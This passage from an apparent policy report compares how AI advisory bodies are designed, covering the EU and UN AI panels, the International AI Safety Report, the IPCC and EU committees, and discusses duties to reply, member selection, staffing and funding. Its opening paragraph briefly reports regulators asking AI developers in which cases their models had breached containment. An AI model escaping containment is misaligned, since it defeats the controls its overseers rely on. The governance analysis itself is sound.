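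So far the panel has worked by simpler means. After a special meeting on 9 October 2026 with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, the AI Office included the panel's questions for OpenAI and Anthropic in its own requests. According to the European Commission, the companies had to say in which cases their models had breached containment, whether the EU was affected and what they had changed as a result. The AI Office wanted those answers as much as the panel did. Formal rights matter more when the AI Office does not share the panel's interest in getting an answer.

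### "Act or explain" in EU financial supervision

EU financial law imposes a firmer duty to reply. The European Systemic Risk Board, which EU legislators set up in 2010 after the financial crisis, monitors risks to the financial system as a whole. Its voting members include the governors of the national central banks and the heads of the EU's financial supervisory authorities. It can send non-binding warnings and recommendations to national governments, national authorities and EU bodies.

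The Board's founding law, Regulation 1092/2010, requires recipients of a recommendation to report what they have done about it and justify any failure to act, a rule usually called "act or explain". If the Board considers the explanation inadequate, it informs the recipient and the Council, so a government that ignores a recommendation has to account for itself to ministers from the other member states.

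The duty to respond applies only to recommendations, not to warnings, which describe a danger without proposing a remedy. A qualified alert under the AI Act resembles a warning because it must contain facts and reasons but need not propose any action. Copying the financial rule word for word would therefore not close the gap in the AI regulation. The EU panel could include a specific recommendation in each alert, so that an official who closes it would be rejecting a definite proposal.

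Recommendations are also harder to adopt. The Systemic Risk Board needs two-thirds of the votes cast to pass one, or to publish a warning or recommendation. In effect, its drafters accepted a higher voting threshold in exchange for the duty to reply.

The Board then grades recipients that have acted as fully, largely or partially compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant. If a recipient has not acted, the Board judges whether its explanation is sufficient. A government can therefore reject a recommendation and still pass if its reasons are good. This makes the duty easier to accept and the answers more informative, because a government with a real objection doesn't need to disguise a refusal as partial compliance.

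The grades measure how closely a country's measures match the recommendation, not why the country took them. Suppose the Board recommends a limit on risky mortgages to three governments. The first adopted such a limit two years earlier, the second adopts one because of the recommendation, and the third explains convincingly that its housing market is different. The first two will be graded fully compliant, although the Board has influenced only the second. The third will be graded as having a sufficient explanation, and its officials may have learned a good deal about their own market from the Board.

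Published assessments have generally given most recipients high grades. Part of the reason may be that central bank governors help adopt the recommendations their own countries must then follow, and are unlikely to vote for many that their countries could not accept. A high grade is therefore evidence that a recipient followed a recommendation, but not necessarily that the recommendation changed what the recipient did.

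Even so, the grading has effects that an ordinary duty to reply does not. Somebody has to decide in advance what would count as compliance, so the recommendation has to be specific. Weak answers are easier to notice next to better ones from other countries. The record also remains when officials change.

Whether this would work for AI depends on who receives the advice. The Systemic Risk Board writes to many authorities with comparable duties, and its grades get much of their influence from letting those authorities be compared. The EU panel writes mostly to the AI Office, which has no peers to be compared with. The approach would work better for advice to the 27 member states' market surveillance authorities, because one recommendation could go to all of them.

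### How the UN mandate narrowed in 2025

The UN panel has no right to information from companies or governments, and nobody has a duty to reply to it. Successive drafts of its mandate show which powers governments considered. The Global Digital Compact had left the mandate's details to a separate negotiation in New York, led by the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain.

The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (28 February 2025) collected ideas from the first consultations. In the paper, the panel would watch for new developments, give early warnings about fast-moving technologies and start research on gaps in countries' capacity. It would also publish its reports before each Dialogue, in all six official UN languages.

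The first full draft followed on 19 March. CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) describes a panel with a committee of 20 experts, who would choose the research areas and oversee all of the panel's output, and a committee of 40, who would contribute. The draft no longer mentioned early warnings, but it called for "timely and adaptive outputs" and for the panel to undertake analysis and identify biases in AI models.

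Businesses disliked some of this. In its comments on the draft, the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) wanted a clear statement that the panel would not carry out new research, but would collect and distil existing findings from bodies such as the OECD and national AI safety institutes. It also proposed deleting the reference to model biases. It welcomed the plan to keep the Dialogue's results non-binding so that participants would not have to negotiate over wording.

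The two ambassadors issued a first revision on 15 May, after five readings of that draft, according to the timetable in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*. The panel's procedural position was strongest in this revision. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) describes the revision's new "Plenary on AI", a subsidiary body of the General Assembly that would meet twice a year, hear the panel's progress reports, discuss its work and respond with suggestions. Governments would have had to meet regularly with the panel's work on the agenda, though they would have had no duty to reply to it.

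The second revision, on 4 June, replaced the Plenary with one exchange a year in the Assembly. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) also notes that the annual report, which had been "policy-relevant", now also had to be non-prescriptive. The draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities*, limited the panel to "synthesizing and analyzing existing research", much as the Chamber of Commerce had asked. It also dropped the word "timely" and the reference to model biases. This is a case of uptake because the Chamber's requests reappear in the text, but several governments may have wanted the same things without prompting from business.

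The draft drew criticism from both sides. Global Partners Digital, a civil society organisation that followed the talks, called it a "clear regression" in *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) because it gave states more control over appointments and left less room for other participants. The paper also reported that the G77, the main coalition of developing countries, and China could not support the text. They wanted more help for developing countries with their own AI policies and a leading role for governments.

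The third revision, on 24 June, restored the possibility of two exchanges a year and allowed the panel to form working groups and consult outside experts, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). It also included plans for a separate Assembly resolution on AI governance, which became a point of contention. A change that attracted less attention concerned the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, which takes place in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. The second revision had provided that the panel "shall be reviewed" there, while the United Nations' third revision allowed the Assembly to decide at that review on the panel's "continuation". Needing governments to renew it would give the panel a reason to be careful about embarrassing them.

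On 17 July the two ambassadors sent out a fourth revision. Their letter, which Chan Valverde (2025) signed for Costa Rica, called it the final draft and gave governments until one o'clock the next afternoon to object, with silence counting as agreement. The Assembly adopted a different text on 26 August, without a vote according to the UN General Assembly's own record. The United Nations' fourth revision had provided for negotiations on a declaration about AI governance, but the final resolution was weaker on this point and provided only for consultations to agree on "common understandings". CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) describes this as the most significant late change.

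| Text (2025) | What the panel would produce | Exchanges with the General Assembly | What governments would negotiate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February | Assessments at least once a year, briefs, early warnings | None specified | Nothing; non-binding results only |
| Zero draft, 19 March | Timely outputs, including an annual report on research trends | None specified | Nothing; a co-chairs' summary |
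| First revision, 15 May | A "policy-relevant" annual report, and briefs | Two a year, in a new Plenary on AI | A declaration |
| Second revision, 4 June | A "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" annual report, and briefs | One a year | A chapter in the Compact review |
| Third revision, 24 June | As above | Up to two a year | An Assembly resolution |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | As above | Up to two a year | A declaration |
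| Resolution 79/325, 26 August | As above | Up to two a year | Common understandings |

The later drafts kept the panel's right to issue briefs on its own initiative. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) allows it to issue thematic briefs as it "deems necessary", and the panel used that right for its brief on the Hugging Face breach. But the resolution describes the purpose of the exchanges in the Assembly as "to hear views". It requires the panel's co-chairs to listen to governments but does not oblige governments to say what they will do about the panel's findings.

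The non-prescriptive rule, often read as a limit on tone, has a larger effect on what anyone could be obliged to answer. A government can accept or refuse a recommendation to keep activity logs for two years, but the finding that investigators have often lacked logs contains no proposal to accept or refuse. A duty to reply could still fit the UN panel if governments had to state whether they agree with a finding and which of their existing rules, if any, deal with the problem. That would leave the choice of policy to them and show the panel which countries had no rules on the problem.

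### How much to ask for

One objection to strong procedural rights is that governments may refuse to create a body that has them, or may create it without the countries that matter most. On this view, the UN panel's mandate had to be weak for every member state to let the resolution through.

The drafting history supports this only in part. Governments did drop the Plenary on AI, and the result did pass without a vote. But the Assembly never voted on the first revision, so nobody can know whether it would have failed. Global Partners Digital reports that the G77 and China raised objections about support for developing countries and the position of states, and CADE singles out a dispute over whether governments themselves would negotiate a resolution. Governments seem to have objected much less to letting the panel decide when to publish a brief or whom to consult than to commitments about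 their own conduct.

In September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which warns of serious risks from the most advanced models. Its 22 signatories want independent evaluators to have enough access to judge those risks. They also ask UN member states to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross defined thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). An institution that could verify what developers do would have far stronger rights than the UN panel. The United States, China and Britain have not signed the call.

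Stubb would personally like something similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, within the UN. But he wants to keep the form open so that countries do not reject the idea merely because of the UN label, as DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul* (2026) reports from an interview with Politico. Støre would be glad to see the G7 and G20 take up the subject, since they are smaller and more focused. Both men seem to be flexible about where the mandate sits in order to keep a strong one possible. If the United States and China stayed out, the inspectorate would have no right to inspect most of the leading developers at home.

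The EU could go further than the UN because its panel did not need a new agreement among rivals. The panel was set up under a law that already gave the Commission power to demand documents from companies, and the panel's rights are mostly ways to trigger that power. The value of such procedural rights depends on what the body that must respond can do. If the Global Dialogue had the same alert procedure, a two-day meeting would have to decide on measures it has no power to take.

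Drafters with limited bargaining power should start with the rights that demand the least from governments. The first are an advisory body's right to act on its own initiative and its freedom to publish without prior approval, because these let it choose when to speak and don't commit anyone else to anything. Next comes a duty on officials to give reasons by a fixed date. Officials keep their power to decide, and a weak body can gain a lot because its members learn from the reasons what evidence would have changed the answer. Compulsory access to companies' information is the most valuable right for a body that monitors AI developers, and the hardest to obtain, since it requires a law backed by penalties.

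Some of this can wait for a later revision. The EU panel must review its rules of procedure with the secretariat at least every two years, and could then propose that the AI Office explain each closed alert to the members in confidence. For the UN panel, the review of the Global Digital Compact could include a request for written responses to its findings. That request would be modest enough to be adopted, particularly if a few governments had already begun to send responses voluntarily.

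## Choosing members and organising committees

A mandate can oblige officials to respond to an advisory body, but whether they believe its reports depends largely on who wrote them. Its founders can choose members for their knowledge or as representatives of governments and interest groups.

Experts make a body credible because other specialists respect their judgement. They may still fail to persuade a government that had no say in choosing them, especially if most come from a few rich countries. Government nominees help because they can explain at home a text they have argued over for months, and because a ministry finds it harder to dismiss a report that its own nominee helped to shape. But readers who know that a member answers to a government will wonder whether a finding reflects the evidence or that government's position.

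When governments negotiated the UN's AI panel, they disagreed about how much influence they should have over it. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the talks, describes the dispute in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. His bloc wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and to have more say over nominations, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke thinks a panel needs some distance from governments but not complete isolation.

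### How the UN chose 40 people from 2,600

The elements paper that the United Nations circulated in February 2025 proposed open nominations under a selection committee. Negotiators dropped the committee. In the final resolution, the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to launch an open call with published criteria and to recommend 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. The criteria were expertise in AI or related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of regions and genders. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. Governments may nominate people, but their nominations get only "due consideration".

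The call was open from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations. About one applicant in 65 was selected. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union, the education and science agency UNESCO, and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The 19 women and 21 men on the final list come from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, and the other countries on the list have one each.

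The Assembly had created the panel without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the panel's members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) gives the result as 117 in favour and 2 against (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 member states did not vote. China, Russia and most American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

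The American representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. The Associated Press article *UN approves science panel on AI impact* also reports objections that authoritarian governments might influence international bodies with authority over AI, and that the UN had chosen the panel's members in a "nontransparent way".

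The UN defended the panel in general terms. In a statement the same day, which the UN reproduced, Guterres said the members had come through an "independent review" by the three bodies. In its FAQ, the UN responds to the charge of overreach by saying that the panel cannot set rules or prescribe policy. It adds that the UN does not review or approve the panel's findings.

The second answer is stronger than the first. All three reviewers belong to the UN system, and the digital office also coordinates the panel's secretariat, so calling their review "independent" overstates it. The FAQ lists the criteria but not how the reviewers weighed them. The UN could have published its scoring method without embarrassing any rejected candidate. That might have reassured governments with doubts about the process, though probably not the United States, whose main complaint was that the UN had taken up the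 subject at all. The United States voted against a list that included two Americans, a data mining specialist and a linguist. Having a national on the panel gives a government little sense of ownership if it did not nominate that person.

Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it objected to one expert, Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated. It cited his links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not reject him alone. The resolution requires candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and members to keep disclosing them, but it does not say which interests disqualify anyone.

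Ties to AI companies raise the same difficulty. By Oweke's count, four of the 40 members have their main jobs at big American technology firms. When the co-chairs briefed the Assembly in June 2026, the EU's delegate asked how the panel manages such conflicts and keeps members' employers away from its internal deliberations. According to UN Transcripts, Ressa replied that members serve as individuals, that the membership is balanced, and that any member can challenge the wording of a draft. Collective drafting makes it hard for one member to slip in a favourable phrase, but it does less to stop a member from telling an employer what the others are writing.

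### Nationality and independence in the EU panel

The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) set stricter rules for the EU panel. At least four-fifths of the 60 experts should be nationals of EU countries or of associated states in the European Economic Area, such as Norway and Iceland. Each of these countries should have one to three experts on the panel. The rule does not apply if a country has no qualified candidate, or if applying it would leave gaps in the panel's expertise.

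The list that the European Commission published in November 2026 fits these limits closely. Every one of the 27 member states has at least one expert. Of the 60 experts, 49 come from the area that the four-fifths rule favours, counting Norway and Iceland, which is one more than the minimum. The other 11 include two Americans, two Britons and a Chinese national. France and Germany have three experts each, the same as Belgium, despite their much larger populations.

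A country quota reduces the panel's expertise somewhat, because the fourth-best German candidate may know more than the best candidate from a much smaller state. But the panel also has to help national authorities enforce the AI Act, and an authority may be more willing to ask for help from a panel that has a member from its own country.

The independence rule is firmer. Members may not work for or have a contract with any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, either when they join or during their two-year term. Candidates must also declare relevant jobs, consultancies, research funding and similar ties from the past five years, as well as significant investments, and the Commission publishes the declarations of those it selects. Someone who left an AI company shortly before applying can still qualify, but if they are selected, anyone can look up the connection.

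The UN's approach keeps people with inside knowledge of the newest models on the panel. The EU's panel lacks them and has to learn what it can from hearings and from information the Commission obtains under the AI Act. The EU's choice is better for a body that may trigger enforcement, because a company under investigation would very likely use any link between a panel member and a competitor to attack the panel's advice.

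The weak point of the EU arrangement is that the Commission picks its own advisers. It can also dismiss members it thinks can no longer contribute effectively. Boswell found that the Commission's migration department wanted experts as cover, and an office with that aim could choose agreeable ones. The published criteria and declarations make this easier to notice. The members also name their own chair, who has some say in choosing rapporteurs.

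### Government nominees beside a scientific chair

The International AI Safety Report, a regular review of research on the most capable AI systems, keeps scientists and government nominees in separate roles. Britain commissioned it at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and chose Bengio as chair. According to procedures the UK government published, the secretariat advises on who should join the writing group, but the chair makes the final decision.

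Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel, which the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) describes as nominees from 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The nominees advise the chair on drafts, and the secretariat collects their comments and coordinates the changes. The chair and secretariat look for consensus, but the report can record dissenting views that remain.

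Governments have nominated different kinds of people. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* from July 2025 lists Canada's chief science adviser and a computer scientist from the University of São Paulo among the nominees, and shows that Australia had not yet nominated anyone. The nominees' second task is to share and promote the findings in their own countries. A chief science adviser can take a finding straight to ministers, which a professor usually cannot.

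This arrangement lets governments see the text early and object to mistakes without giving any of them a veto, but it commits them less strongly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) states that the advisory panel "provided technical feedback only" and that neither the panel nor the report endorses any particular policy, so a government does not agree to anything by sending a nominee.

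A government can also leave without stopping the work. The countries that nominated members for the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report included China and India but not the United States, which had backed the first edition a year earlier. The report still came out on schedule, before the next summit in Delhi. If every government had needed to approve the text, an American refusal might have delayed it. The way members were chosen doesn't explain the American absence, because the United States could have nominated its own.

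The Carnegie Endowment (2024) criticised the British-led project for its narrow scope, limited set of stakeholders and short initial mandate. The UN panel is broader on all three counts, since it covers opportunities as well as risks and has a three-year term. Bengio leads the British-led project and co-chairs the UN panel. This should reduce duplication, but a government that distrusts his views on AI risk may distrust both reports.

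### From a first draft to an adopted text

In the IPCC, the UN climate panel, a plenary of member states sets the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval. Oweke writes that governments could not agree on such rules for the AI panel, so its members had to write their own. After the vote in February, Britain's representative urged the panel's members to settle how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish the procedures.

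The members had less than five months between their appointment and the publication of the *Preliminary Report*. Bengio described the process to the Assembly in June:

1. The panel chose seven themes and formed a working group for each. Members ranked the groups and joined those where they could contribute most.
2. A volunteer facilitator in each group kept the drafting on schedule and brought problems to a weekly meeting of the whole panel. Facilitators had no extra say over the content.
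3. Every member could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings.
4. After a meeting in Madrid in April, a small editorial group took the urgent decisions. It included at least one volunteer from each working group, and any member could sit in.
5. The whole panel agreed the text by consensus.

Most members attended two or three meetings a week, a heavy load for people with other jobs. Outside reviewers had no formal part in the process, although Bengio told delegates that the panel might set up a way to consult them. Oweke said that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report because they have to appear quickly.

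Ressa told the Assembly that forty scientists who must agree "build toward the center", and that governments should treat the report as a minimum statement of the panel's concern. In the month the report came out, she told reporters that the panel had included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National. Under a strict consensus rule, one member can hold up a sentence, so the four members who work for technology firms could have more influence than their tenth of the seats suggests. Ressa said that members can record that they do not support a wording, and that their dissent remains visible.

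An official can quote a cautious text without much fear that a panel member will contradict it. But it gives little help to a ministry that must decide now about a contested risk. The ministry would learn more from a paragraph giving the range of expert opinion and the reasons for it than from a sentence that everyone could accept. A panel can write such a paragraph without taking a vote, as long as it does not treat disagreement as a failure.

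The EU's two consultative committees adopt their opinions by vote. According to the European Court of Auditors, the European Economic and Social Committee assigns a request to one of its thematic sections and appoints a rapporteur. Staff give the rapporteur background documents and earlier opinions. A study group with equal numbers from employers, workers and civil society discusses the drafts. The section then votes, and the full committee adopts the opinion by simple majority. In urgent cases, a single rapporteur-general can take a draft straight to the full committee. The committee used fast-track procedures for 86 of its 1,015 opinions between 2019 and 2024. These procedures save time but leave the three sides fewer chances to find a compromise.

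The rapporteur decides how widely to consult outsiders. Some of the opinions the auditors sampled drew on public hearings or regional studies, while some from the European Committee of the Regions relied mainly on organisations based in Brussels.

Because members of these committees represent interests, much of the committees' specialist knowledge comes from outside experts. The auditors found that the committees used such experts for 84 per cent of opinions between 2019 and 2024, though neither had transparent criteria for choosing them. At the Committee of the Regions, the rapporteur picks the expert, and there is no central register of past advisers. The Economic and Social Committee keeps a register and asks candidates for a CV, and the president of the section makes the appointment.

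The experts help to draft the opinions and may accompany the rapporteur to meetings with EU institutions, so a poor choice can affect the text directly. The auditors warned of bias and damage to the committees' reputations, and asked both committees to publish criteria by December 2026. They found a weakness in the procedure but did not examine the content of the opinions, so they did not show that any opinion was biased.

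The UN panel could run into the same problem. Its resolution lets it consult outside experts informally but requires only candidates and members to disclose their interests. The panel could close this gap itself by publishing the names and interests of everyone who comments on a draft.

| Body | Who chooses the members | Who chooses the chair | Who settles the wording | What happens to disagreement |
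|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN AI panel | Secretary-General recommends, General Assembly appoints | The members, who elect two co-chairs | The 40 members, by consensus | Contested findings need more evidence; members can register dissent |
| EU Scientific Panel | The Commission, after an open call | The members | A rapporteur drafts; members vote on alerts | The majority decides on alerts |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair has the final say on writers; governments nominate advisers | Britain | The chair and writers | The report can record it |
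| Economic and Social Committee | Governments nominate, the Council appoints | The members | The full committee, by simple majority | The majority decides, after a search for compromise |
| IPCC | Its elected scientific leadership selects authors, mostly from government nominations | Governments elect the chair | Authors write the chapters; governments approve the summary | Any government can hold up a sentence of the summary |

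### Line-by-line approval by governments

*Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (United Nations University, 2025) notes that people have often compared the UN's AI panel with the IPCC. The two differ mainly in the last stage of producing a report. IPCC authors write long chapters, which other experts and governments review, and then draft a short summary for policymakers. Government delegates spend between a few days and two weeks with the authors, going through the summary sentence by sentence. Delegates can propose new wording, and the authors judge whether it agrees with the chapters. A sentence passes when no government still objects. Governments accept the chapters as a whole rather than line by line.

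Governments can therefore remove or soften a statement, but they should not be able to make the summary contradict the underlying science. In 2014 they removed figures that grouped countries by income from a summary on cutting emissions, because the grouping affected the question of who should pay for the cuts. The figures remained in the full report, which far fewer officials read.

Such deletions seem to be the exception. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared successive versions of several summaries. Government review and approval usually lengthened them, by 17 to 53 per cent. The summaries shrank where a subject was politically sensitive and delegates could not agree. Length is a crude measure, since a longer text can also be more hedged. Still, the result suggests that approval harms the summaries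 mainly through omissions on the points that matter most in negotiations.

The evidence that approval binds governments is weaker. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5 °C of warming. Two months later, at the climate conference in Katowice, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report. Approval had not committed them to act on it or even to praise it. Approval probably did make the findings more awkward for them to dispute, and the disagreement at Katowice was over the word "welcome".

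The procedure is also slow. An IPCC cycle takes six or seven years, and Oweke reports that approval has become harder as climate change has grown more politicised. The AI panel has to report every year on a technology that changes within months. Its subjects also include human rights and the concentration of power, on which governments disagree at least as sharply as they do on emissions. If 40 scientists already drift towards the centre, a text that any of 193 governments could veto would probably contain little of interest.

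Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggested a middle course while the UN was still negotiating. Under their plan, which *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) sets out, an advisory council could amend the panel's report if two-thirds of its members approved each change. The council would try to approve the final report by consensus and, if that failed, by a two-thirds vote. In a council of 30, one objector could no longer block a sentence, but 11 could block the whole report. Morse, Trager and Lall justify the threshold by noting that the General Assembly also needs two-thirds for its most important decisions.

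Governments did not adopt the idea, and the AI panel decides the final text of its reports. It could still give governments some of the sense of ownership that approval is meant to create by inviting written comments on a draft and publishing them with its answers. A government that had corrected an error about its own country would have one less reason to ignore the report. Publishing the comments would also make any government's demand for a deletion public.

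## Staff, money and who controls them

Members of an advisory body usually have other jobs, so its secretariat does much of the work of turning their views into a published text. The staff prepare agendas, collect evidence, draft or edit, check for conflicts of interest and keep records. Whoever employs them can therefore affect which subjects the body takes up, and how quickly, without changing its conclusions.

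In the EU's two consultative committees, staff influence begins before drafting starts. The European Court of Auditors found that staff at the European Economic and Social Committee had prepared a package of background material for the rapporteur in 28 of the 30 cases it sampled. At the Committee of the Regions, a policy officer writes an analysis for the rapporteur. The auditors found such an analysis in 23 of 30 cases, and the other seven went through fast-track procedures that left no time for it. A rapporteur with a few weeks to write will probably begin with the staff's material, and may never see what they left out.

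Checking for conflicts of interest also gives staff power. If they overlook a member's consultancy, a company under scrutiny can later use it to discredit the advice, while overly strict checks can keep a well-informed critic off a task.

Staff also preserve knowledge of a body's past work when its members leave. Members' terms are short, and the Commission could in principle replace all 60 EU experts in 2028. A new member who wants to know why the panel dropped a warning two years earlier, or which official used to answer its letters, has to ask the staff or search their files. Those files may be incomplete, since the auditors found that neither committee had past data readily available on whether its opinions had met the EU institutions' deadlines.

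### The AI Office as host and audience

The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, jointly provide the EU Scientific Panel's secretariat. Under the Commission's regulation, the secretariat manages conflicts of interest, checks that members follow the rules of procedure and do the tasks requested of them, and handles national authorities' requests for help. Members must respond to its messages and finish their work by the deadlines in the rules.

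The secretariat proposes those rules and can veto any it opposes. Adoption also takes a simple majority of members, so the experts can reject a proposal. If most of them wanted a rule requiring the AI Office to tell them in confidence why it had closed an alert, a secretariat that includes AI Office staff could decline to propose it.

The AI Office can also dismiss an expert who breaks the independence requirements, so the office that receives the panel's warnings helps judge whether the people who write them have a conflict of interest. Outsiders can at least check its judgement against the experts' published declarations.

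The rules on pay also favour work that the AI Office requests. The Commission pays experts who act as rapporteurs or contributors on those tasks, but it pays nothing for work that members begin themselves, including a qualified alert. As a hypothetical example, three members who each spent 15 days preparing an alert would give up €20,250 that they could have earned from requested tasks at €450 a day. Experts who expect the AI Office to close the alert without giving reasons have even less incentive to spend unpaid weeks on it. The Commission reimburses travel for the panel's activities only within the funds its departments receive each year, which limits how often the whole panel can meet in person.

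The present rule pays panel members for answering the AI Office's questions but not for raising alerts. A fee for each alert would give members a financial reason to raise alarms, and a company could use this to question their motives. Paying every member for a fixed number of days, to spend on any of the panel's tasks, would avoid both problems. Five days a year for all 60 experts would cost €135,000 at the same assumed fee, though the Commission would have to amend the regulation first.

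Staff shared with the AI Office know which guidelines and investigations are under way, and can tell the panel's members when an answer would be useful. After one special meeting, the AI Office included the panel's questions for OpenAI and Anthropic in its own requests, and sharing staff probably made that easier. The Joint Research Centre does not enforce the AI Act, so its staff have less to lose from an awkward opinion.

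### Who staffs and pays for the UN panel

When governments negotiated the UN panel's mandate, they tried to keep UN staff out of its scientific work. According to Oweke, they wanted the UN to provide only administrative and logistical help, and they did not want its Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat. He explains that UN bodies with overlapping mandates compete for a shrinking pool of donor money, and that some give governments advice based on self-serving readings of the rules. Governments preferred to draw on the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, which brings together the UN bodies that work on AI.

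The UN General Assembly's resolution accordingly names the working group and leaves out the office. But it left the arrangements to the Secretary-General, and Guterres put his technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, and that same office in charge of coordinating the secretariat. The International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO also contribute staff. In its FAQ, the United Nations says the secretariat provides logistical and administrative support and "other substantive support as requested by the Panel", and does not direct the scientific work. By Oweke's account, substantive support is more than governments had in mind, although the panel has to ask for it.

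The resolution provided no new money. It asked the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources" and encouraged governments, companies, foundations and others to make voluntary, publicly disclosed contributions. In February 2026 a journalist mentioned talk of the UN running out of money in July, the month of the first Global Dialogue, and asked Guterres how it would support the panel. According to the UN transcript, Guterres replied that he had no doubt about finding funds for a purpose of global interest and that he expected member states to pay their dues.

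The panel's *Preliminary Report* names four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the report gives no amounts or conditions and does not separate money from help in kind. For example, the panel met in Madrid in April, but readers cannot tell whether Spain contributed money, the meeting or both. The panel seems to run on a mixture of UN staff time and voluntary contributions, in unknown proportions.

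Donors' links to AI companies are the most sensitive part of the panel's funding. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assesses, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. A conflict is a reason to check the panel's findings on those companies, but it does not show that a donor altered any of them. Tucker and colleagues also stress that the missing figures are not evidence of capture. In its report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) states that it "exercised full discretion" over the content. But a donor can still affect the panel's work without changing the text, by paying for a brief on one subject and not on another.

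Tucker and colleagues therefore want donors to pay into a common pool, so that no government's money is tied to a particular product. They also want the panel to publish the amounts and conditions of donations, set up a standing committee on conflicts of interest, and keep its scientific work clearly separate from the UN technology office, which has policy aims. They note that the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps individual forms confidential and has a standing committee review them. They prefer full publication for the AI panel because the panel has itself warned, in its report, about the concentration of power in a few firms. One of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, so the criticism does not come from opponents of the idea.

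### Why cost per opinion misleads

The EU's two consultative committees have their own staffs and much larger budgets. The 2024 figures below come from the auditors, except for the amounts per head and per document, which are calculated by division.

| 2024 | European Economic and Social Committee | European Committee of the Regions |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 712 | 587 |
| Budget | €165 million | €122 million |
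| Personnel spending (72 per cent) | €119 million | €88 million |
| Personnel spending per member of staff | €167,000 | €150,000 |
| Opinions and other documents | 142 | 57 |
| Budget per document | €1.16 million | €2.14 million |

The auditors declined to compare costs with the number of opinions because they thought the unique nature of the committees' work meant the result "would not be meaningful". The last row of the table supports their view. The Economic and Social Committee issued 213 documents in 2023 but only 142 in 2024, a European election year, because the institutions ask for fewer opinions at the beginning and end of a parliamentary term. If the 2024 budget had paid for the 2023 output, each document would have cost €0.77 million, a third less, even if nobody had worked more efficiently.

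The Committee of the Regions looks almost twice as expensive per opinion as the European Economic and Social Committee, but its staff also run networks of local politicians and a large annual event for regions and cities. Both budgets pay for buildings and for translation into the EU's 24 languages. A committee could lower its cost per opinion by splitting one opinion into two or issuing more short endorsements, but legislators would learn less from it.

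### A budget for a panel of 40

A more useful approach is to calculate what the work requires. The example here is a panel of 40 unpaid scientists that must publish an annual report and three thematic briefs a year in the six official UN languages. The plan follows the United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026), a summary of a meeting of diplomats and experts, which advises that effective panels rely on a small, empowered writing team and clear procedures for comments and revisions. All the quantities and prices are assumptions.

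| Work for the writing team | Assumption | Days a year |
|---|---|---|
| Research and drafting for seven working groups | 60 days each | 420 |
| Joining the chapters and editing the report | One editor for about five months | 100 |
| Answering outside reviewers | 1,500 comments at 20 minutes each | 65 |
| Thematic briefs | Three at 70 days each | 210 |
| Total | | 795 |

A full-time employee works about 210 days a year after leave, illness and training, so 795 days require 3.8 writers, or four in practice. The panel also needs one person to run the secretariat, one to organise meetings and travel, one to look after finances, records and declarations of interest, and one to handle publication and contact with governments. The cost of €150,000 for each of these eight posts comes from the Committee of the Regions' personnel spending per head. If that spending includes allowances for the committee's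 members, the figure is somewhat too high.

| Item | Assumption | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 8 at €150,000 | €1,200,000 |
| Two meetings in person | For each, 45 people at €3,000, plus €40,000 for rooms and interpreters | €350,000 |
| Translation | 45,000 words into five languages at €0.20 a word | €45,000 |
| Outside reviewers | 35 at €1,000 | €35,000 |
| Design and launch events | Lump sum | €60,000 |
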